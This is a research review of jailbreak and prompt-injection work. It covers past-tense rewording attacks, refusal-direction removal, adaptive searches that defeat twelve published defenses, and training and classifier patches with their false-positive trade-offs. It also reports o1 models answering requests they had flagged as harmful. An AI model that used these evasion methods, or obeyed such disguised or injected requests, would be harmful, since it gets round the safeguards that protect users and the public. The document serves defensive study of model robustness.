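They used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each request 20 times, and an attack on a request succeeded if at least one reply was harmful. The table gives the success rates as judged by GPT-4 and, for the past tense, also by Meta's Llama-3 70B, a stricter judge.

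| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, stricter judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |
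| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

The 20 attempts account for only part of this success rate. A single past-tense attempt on GPT-4o succeeded 57% of the time. If attempts were independent, the rate would have passed the 88% reached after 20 by the third attempt, so the remaining refusals must have been concentrated on certain requests. For most models, the attack almost always worked on requests about hacking and fraud, and worked less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in these last three categories contain more telltale words.

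R2D2 is an open model trained to resist suffix attacks, which add an automatically optimized string of characters to a request. The training did little to stop requests rephrased in the past tense. GPT-4o shows a similar pattern. According to the stricter judge, suffixes developed on another model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of those to GPT-4o, while past-tense questions worked on 47% and 65%, respectively. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that newer models can be patched against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. However, the suffixes might have transferred badly to GPT-4o for reasons unrelated to any patch.

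In successful attacks on the o1 models, the reasoning summaries often described the request as potentially harmful, but the models answered anyway because the question was about history. Many of these answers were too general to help an attacker much, so the attack success rates of 84% and 78% probably overstate the danger. OpenAI's filter in front of both models blocked, on average, 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

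### A patch for the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a short refusal. They tested it on the other 50 requests. The number of refusals stayed the same in every run, but they mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation to keep the model from refusing too much. (The second column follows from the shares in the first.)

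| Refusals as a share of the training data | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | none | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

The patch worked on harmful past-tense requests that were not in its training data. But stopping the last quarter of the attacks raised the false positive rate from 6% to 22%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that more training data would improve this trade-off. They did not test the patched model on the future tense or any other disguise, so the experiment cannot show whether the model learned anything beyond the past-tense pattern.

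The false positive test could also have missed the most likely side effect, which is refusing harmless questions about the past. Its 100 harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic, but there was no separate test of questions about the past. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports a similar side effect from a jailbreak defense for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. The defense caused all three models tested to refuse more harmless questions about historical events.

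### Why refusals crossed languages but not tenses

Earlier studies had found that refusal training in English carries over to other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model trained mostly on English converts other languages into similar internal representations, so a refusal learned in one language applies in the others. Past and present tense differ in meaning, so they need different representations. On this account, past-tense requests are a case of mismatched generalization, since the model understands them but has not learned to refuse them.

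They did not compare the representations, so this is a hypothesis, though a plausible one. It points to a difficulty for developers, who have to teach the model which details are dangerous in any tense. The model can ignore a change of language, since a translated request means the same as the original, but it has to take tense into account because many questions about how people did something are ordinary history.

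Unfamiliarity alone may not explain the results, because the future tense worked less well than the past on every model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that harmful requests in the training data may more often concern future or hypothetical events than past ones, or that models may have learned to treat questions about the past as harmless. They expect it to be easier to reject harmful outputs, or detect harm in a model's internal states, than to patch every possible wording of the input.

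### Rewordings and newer models

Developers have since replaced all these models, so the rates don't describe current ones. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about US crime, still includes past-tense requests, but the newest OpenAI models it covers are o1 and o3-mini. In *PAST2HARM*, Mukhopadhyay (2026) found that past-tense prompts could still get recent image generators to produce forbidden pictures.

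The evidence on current text models is better for other rewordings than for the past tense. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of obscuring a request almost always failed. Rewriting a request once as a persuasive appeal worked 0.7% to 9.5% of the time, depending on the model. An adaptive search, which revised the prompt after each reply, worked 9.7% to 12.1% of the time. Although Fable 5.1 was the newest model, the two attacks used on all three models succeeded most often against it, at 8.19% overall compared with 2.72% against Fable 5.

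Plausible excuses can still work too. In *ADVERSA* (2026), presenting a request as graduate research succeeded on the first try against both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study had only five conversations per model, too few to show how often such rewordings succeed.

These results suggest that current models recognize most fixed disguises but are more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps changing the wording. Training on one disguise at a time will probably not fix this weakness, so some researchers have tried to train models for a more general property.

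### Giving a disguised request the plain request's answer

If a model refuses a plainly stated request, that refusal is also the right response when the request is disguised. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used this to train models to treat the disguised version like the plain one.

In the first of their two methods, they record the model's refusal of a plain harmful request, then fine-tune the model to give that same refusal when the request is inside a jailbreak. Nobody has to write the refusals, and when the developer's policy changes, the updated model can generate new ones.

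The second method works on the model's activations. It minimizes

average of ‖h(disguised prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. The average covers only the text that the two prompts share at the end. This suits a jailbreak that surrounds an unchanged request with other text. A past-tense version changes the request itself, so there may be almost no shared text to compare.

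For training, they disguised harmful requests with role play, added text before or after them, or hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain version and answered the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful:

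| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless refused, XSTest | Harmless refused, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Matching answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |

Matching answers stopped far more attacks but also caused many more false positives on WildJailbreak. Irpan and colleagues did not include harmless examples in the training, and they expect that adding some would reduce the false positives. Some of their other training settings caused fewer false positives but improved safety less.

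These figures don't clearly show how well the training generalizes. The tests combined jailbreak types from the training data with new ones in a single rate, and none of the attacks were adapted to the trained model. The effect on general ability is also unclear, because the jailbreak experiment doesn't include a general knowledge score for the untrained model.

The gains also varied between models. On Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, matching answers cut the success rate on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 33.7%. The same procedure using refusals recorded from an older model cut it to 3.9% but produced more false positives.

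Training for consistency can also spread a mistake. If the model answers a plain harmful request, the training will teach it to answer the disguised version too, so Irpan and colleagues removed such cases. The method replaces a list of correct answers, but they still had to choose which disguises to use as attacks.

### Correcting the model's own answers

A model that trains on recorded refusals can memorize their wording. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* describes a version in which the model writes a new answer to the disguised request at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores each word fragment of that answer:

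penalty = log P(fragment | disguised request, current model) − log P(fragment | plain request, original model)

Suppose the current model begins an answer with an agreeable word that it gave a probability of 0.5. If the original model would have given that word a probability of 0.001 after the plain request, the penalty is log 500, or about 6.2. Training makes such openings less likely and favors text that the original model would have written in its refusal. The model's answers change as it trains, so the corrections apply to its current mistakes. The disguised requests stay the same, however, so this is not the full search for new attacks that Mądry and colleagues used with images.

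The researchers trained three open models on 100 harmful requests disguised as role play or fictional scenarios. They then tested the models on different requests disguised in the same way. Both forms of consistency training reduced the success rate of these static attacks from 32–38% to 4% or less.

They also built an adaptive attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning against each defended model separately. For each request, it had eight sessions of five attempts and could revise its prompt after each reply. The table gives the share of 83 requests on which at least one attempt succeeded:

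| Model | No consistency training | Recorded answers | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The abstract and main text give different averages for training on recorded answers, so those rates are uncertain, but the newer method did better overall in every version.

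This is stronger evidence than a test with fixed prompts, but the attacker was limited. It started from examples of the same role-play and scenario attacks that the defense had trained on, and the test did not include encodings, suffixes or many-shot prompts. The attacker's training may also have worked poorly against the best-defended models, because every refusal scored zero and a model that refused almost everything gave it very little to learn from. Training the attacker on a weaker model first would help show whether the defense is as strong as it looks.

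Not all the jailbreak results show the "minimal capability degradation" mentioned in the title. The table shows accuracy on difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and mathematics problems (MATH-500).

| Model and test | Before training | Recorded answers | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
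| gpt-oss-20b, science | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, mathematics | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |

Training on recorded answers made gpt-oss-20b resist every attack but left it nearly useless. Training gpt-oss-20b on its own answers preserved most of its ability, but Qwen3-8B lost about 20 percentage points on both tests when trained the same way. The paper gives no false positive rate for either kind of jailbreak training, and reports only that gpt-oss-20b refused many more harmless requests after training on recorded answers.

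### Latent adversarial training

Unlike consistency training, latent adversarial training can work without examples of disguised requests. It searches for a change to the model's activations that makes the model produce a harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. This resembles adversarial training on images, which changes pixels instead of activations. Many differently worded jailbreaks may affect the activations in similar ways, so the training could protect against prompts that nobody has written yet.

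*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that existing methods search too narrowly, exposing the model to too few kinds of harmful behaviour during training. It proposes a search with no fixed target answer, and reports better robustness without a loss of usefulness.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared latent adversarial training with their own method. They found that latent adversarial training protected well against several kinds of jailbreak but often made models refuse harmless requests. On Llama 2 7B, it raised refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful from 28% to 90%. Each update to the model also took about 11 times as much computation as in ordinary fine-tuning.

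### Refusals that do not depend on one feature

Coalson and Hong's own method starts from a weakness in how models refuse. A model's activations at a given point form a list of numbers, or vector. Researchers can average these vectors over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and the difference between the averages gives a "refusal direction". They can then remove the part of any activation h that lies along this direction r:

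h′ = h − (h · r / ‖r‖²) r

For example, if h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), removing the refusal direction leaves (0, 4). When Coalson and Hong did this throughout Llama 3 8B, the share of plain harmful requests that it answered rose from 2.5% to 92.0%. They also found that six jailbreaks weakened activity along this direction, by up to 83%. They call such a system *fail-open* because the failure of one part lets harmful requests through.

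Fail-closed training tries to give the model backup ways to refuse. It finds a refusal direction, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds a new direction, removes both, and trains again, for up to ten rounds. On harmless prompts, it removes nothing and trains the model to keep its answers close to the original ones.

They tested five open models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. Neither their method nor latent adversarial training had trained on the six jailbreaks in the test, but they had used five of them, with other requests, to choose the best round of their own training. The table gives averages over the five models, calculated from their results:

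| Measure | Original models | Latent adversarial training | Fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 28.4% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful | 7.6% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| Refusals of ordinary prompts | 1.6% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy on general tests | 63.4% | 62.1% | 62.9% |

The difference in attack success between the two methods was not statistically significant. They differed more in false positives, but that comparison may favor fail-closed training because its training data included 200 harmless prompts from the same collection as the 50 test prompts that looked harmful.

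Some failures are also not visible in the averages. An attack that reverses the order of the words in a request still worked on Gemma 2 9B 21.5% of the time after fail-closed training, but never after latent adversarial training. When the attacker could write the first words of the model's answer, attacks on Llama 3 8B still succeeded more than 83% of the time after fail-closed training. When an attacker tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request, the success rate on Llama 2 7B fell from 98% before the training to 14% after it. The attacks did not include past-tense requests.

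Some evidence suggests that the backups work as intended. After the training, removing all ten directions from Llama 3 8B raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0% to only 1%. But when the researchers searched the trained model more thoroughly for a new refusal direction, removing that one direction raised the share to 17%. The same test on the original model gave 93%, so the training greatly reduced the dependence on single features but did not eliminate it. Half of the ten directions were barely active on harmful prompts, so it is not entirely clear what produces the refusals.

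Three of the six jailbreaks were optimized against each defended model, so the test was partly adaptive. These were existing methods that searched for a harmful answer, and none was designed to suppress several refusal directions at once. This matters because, as *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes, attackers with access to a model's weights have defeated other defenses based on internal activations by searching for inputs that produce both a harmful answer and harmless-looking activations. Circuit Breakers, a defense that disrupts harmful internal states, was also defeated. After three changes, the attack its developers had used to test it succeeded every time.

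## Blocking a class of jailbreaks after seeing one example

Attackers broke Circuit Breakers within hours of its release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should plan for such failures. They would watch for new jailbreaks in use and quickly train the system to block the whole class, instead of looking for a defense that nobody can break. The paper's experiments are the strongest evidence that patches against known jailbreaks can generalize.

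### From one attack to a thousand

The method needs only one example of a successful jailbreak. A language model summarizes how the example works, then writes a prompt in the same style for a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B do this about 1,000 times for each technique. They then fine-tuned a safety classifier on the generated attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.

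Many of the generated prompts did not contain the intended request. One was meant to be a request for bomb-making instructions but was instead a request for a device to warn a community of an emergency. If the training data labels such prompts as attacks, the classifier could learn to block harmless requests.

To measure how well this works, Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench, a benchmark of six jailbreak techniques. The developer sees examples of each technique's known form but not of its variant.

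| Technique | Known form | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewords the request until the target answers | Adds misspellings, translated words and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning in place of a refusal | Adds prefix injection |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with harmful examples | Uses more examples |
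| Crescendo | Escalates over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Uses a simple cipher or number code | Uses Morse code |

The harmful requests in the test attacks differed from those in the training attacks, so a classifier could not succeed by memorizing requests. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, checked each prompt before the target model answered.

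After one example of each technique, the fine-tuned classifier cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% (a factor of more than 240) for the known forms and by 93.6% (a factor of more than 15) for the variants.

If an attack used to work 30% of the time, a 240-fold reduction would lower its success rate to about 0.1%. An attacker would then need about 550 independent attempts for an even chance of success with the known form, but only about 35 with the variant, as in the earlier example of a 15-fold reduction. Altering the technique would undo much of the patch's effect.

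### Text patterns against a trained classifier

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the observed and generated attacks:

| Method | How it works | Performance on variants |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Trains Llama Guard on the attacks | The best of the five |
| Regular expressions | Blocks prompts that match text patterns | Much worse than on known forms |
| Embeddings | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Much worse than on known forms |
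| Examples for the classifier | Shows Llama Guard the five most similar attacks | A smaller loss than the two methods above |
| Defensive text | Adds a reminder to the user's prompt | Sometimes better than on known forms |

A regular expression is a search pattern that can leave some characters unspecified, like a malware signature with wildcards. For each attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had up to five tries to write a pattern that matched the attack but none of a fixed set of harmless prompts. The system then blocked any prompt that matched at least one pattern.

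With one example per technique, the patterns cut the success rate of the known jailbreaks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect than the fine-tuned classifier did when tested on variants.

Both methods used the same generated attacks, so the difference must come from what each could learn from them. A pattern written for number codes, for example, does not match Morse code. Llama Guard, a language model that had already learned to recognize harmful requests, could probably connect one unusual encoding with another.

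### The value of more generated attacks

When the fine-tuned classifier was trained only on the observed examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across known forms and variants. With 1,000 generation attempts per technique, the rate fell to about 1.3%. In the runs with fewer attempts, Peng and colleagues repeated the available attacks to keep the training set the same size. The improvement therefore came from the variety of the attacks rather than longer training.

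The other methods gained less. Using generated attacks roughly halved the jailbreak success rate against regular expressions and embeddings. The defensive text started out better than the fine-tuned classifier but barely improved.

A more capable generating model also helped the fine-tuned classifier, though not as much. Across models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, going from the weakest to the strongest cut the attack success rate by about 40%, but the improvement was not steady. A developer with a limited budget would probably do better to generate more attacks than to pay for a stronger model.

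### False positives

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The increase was smallest for the fine-tuned classifier. Peng and colleagues had set its blocking threshold so that the system's refusal rate on the training data stayed the same.

This test was fairly easy, because the harmless prompts used in training also came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains part of the good result. The collection also left out prompts that automatic filters considered inappropriate, so it probably contained few harmless requests that look harmful. Such requests caused most of the false positives for several of the patches in earlier experiments.

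### What the variants did not test

The variants were static attacks. This matters most for PAIR and Crescendo, which normally revise their prompts after each reply, because the benchmark used prompts that these methods had already produced.

Some variants were less new to the classifier than they appear. It trained on all six techniques together, and the known form of ReNeLLM already used the misspellings, translations and random characters that made the PAIR variant different. The encoded version of Crescendo also resembles the known form of the cipher attack. A stricter test would be to train the classifier on five techniques and attack it with the sixth.

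The many-shot result has another weakness. Llama Guard already blocked ordinary many-shot prompts before any patch, so Peng and colleagues added a fixed sentence addressed to the classifier to each example in the prompt. The patched classifier may have learned only to recognize that sentence.

Peng and colleagues accept that attackers who know how the system works may be able to design new techniques to get around it, and they call for more research on this. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic then used to improve its safeguards. An attacker with a similar system could start from a variant that still works 2% of the time.

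Training on the results of automated attacks may help. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports a preliminary finding by Anthropic that training classifiers on successful prompts from one such attack may improve detection of new ones. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained a classifier in each round against an attacker that kept developing new techniques. The classifier detected an average of 95% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks.

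Clymer and colleagues propose testing patches against people who adapt to them. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several edited versions of it and gives each to a different tester. The testers keep trying to get harmful answers while the developer patches the system. This would measure how much help an attacker can get before the patch arrives and how quickly the attacker can get around it.

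### Anthropic's test on later attacks

Anthropic adopted rapid response for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test with about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier version of its classifiers. Anthropic split the prompts by date, generated variations on those in the earlier half, and trained a classifier on them. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

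This is better evidence than the benchmark's variants in one respect, because people wrote the later attacks while trying to get past a real defense. The training data also came before the test data, as in Pendlebury and colleagues' malware tests. But the later attackers were not facing the patched classifier, and some may have reused techniques from the first half. The result suggests that a patch can stop much of what attackers would have tried next anyway, but it doesn't show how they would respond to the patch.

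However, false positives on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier blocked more general biology. Anthropic expected that adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data would reduce these false positives.

The report also cites Anthropic's earlier classifier research as evidence that training against one category of jailbreak can protect against entirely new ones. Anthropic therefore expected its system to become more robust as patches accumulated, but it also expected some future attacks to bypass these defenses completely and require a different kind of protection.

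### Noticing the first success

A developer has to see a jailbreak before it can generate variations on it. The benchmark gave the defenses successful attacks automatically. Peng and colleagues assume that a real developer could recognize harmful answers after sending them, using checks that are too slow or expensive to run during the conversation.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes three ways of finding jailbreaks. Slower, more accurate classifiers review past conversations, within limits set by privacy and data retention rules. Outside firms watch public forums and black markets. A bug bounty program pays people who report universal jailbreaks, with rewards of $1,500 to $26,000, according to the safeguards report. The bounty works less well if someone else will pay more for a jailbreak, so Anthropic planned to look for signs of such sales.

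In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied whether a detector could keep up with new jailbreaks without human help. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%.

They then retrained the detector every week on new prompts, using its own predictions as labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, and it worked as well as having people label every prompt. The method succeeded because most of these jailbreaks changed slowly. If the detector labels a completely new attack as harmless, however, retraining will reinforce that error.

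Piet and colleagues therefore added a second detector that tests what a suspected jailbreak does. It separates the jailbreak from the request, adds it to other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a language model answers them. This caught some automatically optimized attacks that the first detector had missed. But its false positive rate was 1%, so a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would get about 10,000 false alarms. They suggest using it to flag possible threats for human analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically. They assume that attackers neither know about the detectors nor try to evade them.

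Another approach is to look for prompts that differ from a classifier's training data. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report that their system detected 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks this way, and then needed a median of two training updates to reach its best performance against a new attack. This approach should work well for encoded requests, which look unusual, but it seems less suited to harmful requests in the past tense, which look like ordinary questions about history.

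Collecting attacks for training also lets attackers corrupt the training data through the jailbreaks they submit. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that corrupting 1% of the data could make a classifier block up to 100% of certain harmless prompts or miss up to 96% of certain jailbreaks.

### Response time and time to harm

Even a patch that generalizes well can arrive too late. It can interrupt an attacker's project only if

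time to notice + time to patch < time for which the attacker needs the model

Suppose an attacker needs the model's help for 60 days. If the developer notices the jailbreak after 10 days and patches it 5 days later, the attacker has had 15 days of help and would need four such jailbreaks in a row to finish. This is a serious obstacle if the patch also stops variants, but a minor one if a small edit makes the jailbreak work again.

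Training is usually the shortest part of the delay, so faster training would help little if a developer took two months to notice a jailbreak. Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, but deploying it could take days. It estimated that adjusting its classifiers could often solve a problem within 1 to 10 days, while more basic weaknesses could take weeks or months to fix.

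Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. An attacker working on a 60-day project would then have a working public jailbreak for no more than 6 to 12 days. This forecast does not cover jailbreaks that people keep secret, but Anthropic considered it unlikely that an attacker would find or buy one long before the developer learned of it.

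Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly making all of a developer's safeguards useless. The risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, so a developer who responded within one month would have had time to fix the problem or restrict access to the model. The three-month figure depends on example values chosen for the simulation, so a real developer could have more or less time.

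The simulation also assumes that attackers ask a fixed number of questions a day and gain little from asking more. A later patch would not affect someone who could ask everything on the first day and work from the saved answers. Anthropic acknowledges that a person might get a useful plan from a short conversation and carry it out over weeks without the model. It left such cases out of its main analysis because it thought people trying to build a biological or chemical weapon would benefit far more from ongoing advice.

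That reasoning does not apply to every kind of misuse. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may not be enough where a single answer can cause serious harm, and Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. In those cases, a patch can stop only later attackers, and stopping the first depends on defenses already in place.

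## Twelve published defenses tested by attackers who adapt

Researchers have published many defenses meant to stop unseen attacks, and their own tests often show attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, tested 12 of these defenses with attacks adapted to each one. Against most of them, the attack success rate was above 90%.

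Every attack repeatedly proposed a prompt, scored the result and revised the prompt. Some attacks used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompts that scored well. In others, a language model rewrote promising earlier prompts to find one that worked, with up to 800 queries per task. One attack used gradients. More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers used existing attack ideas and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defense. They also used different benchmarks for different defenses, so the results can't be used to rank all 12.

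Three of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so the model can distinguish it from instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage optimized against known jailbreaks. The best attack on each succeeded at least 95% of the time.

Two other defenses rely on a secret. Data Sentinel gives a separate model a hidden key to repeat, and treats a text as hostile if the model fails to repeat the key after reading it. Attackers still got the protected model to do a different task from the one it was given, with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs an agent (a model that can take actions such as sending email) a second time with a different request. If the agent takes the same action again, MELON flags it as caused by planted text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know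 how MELON worked and 95% when the attacker did.

The remaining seven defenses are three trained models and four detectors.

### Circuit Breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that a model trained to refuse can still produce harmful answers once a jailbreak gets past the refusal. Their method instead disrupts the activations that occur as a model writes a harmful answer.

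The training uses two collections of text. One contains harmful answers, with the requests removed. The other contains ordinary conversations and some proper refusals. The training minimizes

a · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + b · ‖h − h₀‖ on the other text

where h and h₀ are again the activations of the model in training and of the original model. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the activations for harmful text away from their original direction, so the model can no longer continue the answer properly. The second term keeps everything else as it was. The weight a starts high and falls by half during training, while b rises from zero until the two are equal.

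On Llama 3 8B, this cut the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Scores on general tests fell by less than 1%, but refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

Nasr and colleagues attacked Circuit Breakers with reinforcement learning and succeeded on 100% of their test requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The HarmBench classifier determined part of the attacker's score, so the attacker might have learned to fool the classifier without getting useful answers. The researchers say they checked all the successful attacks by hand to rule this out.

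*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported an earlier attack that also succeeded every time. That attack directly changed the numbers that represent the input words, which an ordinary user of a hosted model cannot do. The later attack is more worrying because it used ordinary text.

Circuit Breakers trains a model on harmful answers rather than jailbreak prompts, so it does not quite fit among the defenses that train on existing attacks, where *The Attacker Moves Second* places it. Zou and colleagues expected this training to work however an attacker obtained the answer. The failure of Circuit Breakers suggests that leaving attack examples out of the training does not by itself make a defense general. The training still depends on its examples of harmful text. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, the protection was strongest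 for that category and weaker for less similar ones. An adaptive attacker may be able to find harmful answers that differ enough from the training examples to get past the defense, though neither study tested this explanation.

### StruQ

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign defend against prompt injection. A language model normally receives the user's request and any outside material as one stream of text, so it can mistake an instruction in an email for one from the user. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) separates the request from the outside material with reserved markers and removes any copies of those markers from the outside material.

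The model then has to learn what the markers mean. In about half of its training examples, the outside material is harmless. In about a quarter, it contains an extra instruction, and in the rest it contains a fake reply followed by a new instruction. The correct answer always follows the user's request and ignores any planted instruction.

In tests by StruQ's developers, hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. Two automated attacks succeeded 9% and 58% of the time on a Llama model, and 36% and 56% on a Mistral model. The developers called StruQ "not yet fully secure" and suggested that the automated attacks did better because they fitted the planted text to each task, whereas the planted instructions in StruQ's training examples had nothing to do with the user's task.

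Nasr and colleagues' attacker succeeded in every case they tried. It only had to make the model print a fixed word, but a model that obeys such an instruction may well obey a harmful one. Most of the successful attacks imitated messages from the system's operator, and StruQ's training examples did not include such imitations.

### Meta-SecAlign

Meta-SecAlign trains the model on two answers to each prompt that contains an injected instruction. The preferred answer is what the original model wrote without the injection, and the rejected answer follows the injected instruction. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The method builds on *SecAlign* (2024), which its developers did not consider a complete solution on its own.

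SecAlign's training examples always placed the injection at the end of the outside material. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that this taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own request. They tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. Llama 3.3 70B completed 15.5% of the ordinary tasks after training with injections only at the end, and 84.5% after training with about half of them at the beginning. The first model had learned the position of the injection, which an attacker could easily change.

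The improved version reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 14.7% to 1.9%. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded on 96% of the tasks they selected from the same benchmark. The current version of the Meta-SecAlign paper says the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with those of image classifiers trained on fixed or weak attacks. They argue that only training that searches for new attacks on the current model has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for. This argument fits StruQ and Meta-SecAlign well, because both were trained on simple injections that stayed the same as the model changed.

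### Detectors trained on known attacks

Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial detector from Google, which has not published how it works. The search attack received each detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt and used them to track whether a prompt was getting closer to passing.

The table shows results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, excluding tasks where the search never succeeded.

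| Added defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Search success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

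PIGuard was the hardest to beat, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. PromptGuard left the agent nearly as useful as before but stopped very few attacks. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would probably block real ones too. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either.

The search succeeded less often when the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini. It succeeded on 75% of tasks with no added defense, and on 47% to 81% when a defense was added. But static attacks had succeeded on none of these tasks, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the undefended model was safe.

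### People against automated search

People and the automated search attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every one of them, while the search succeeded on 69%.

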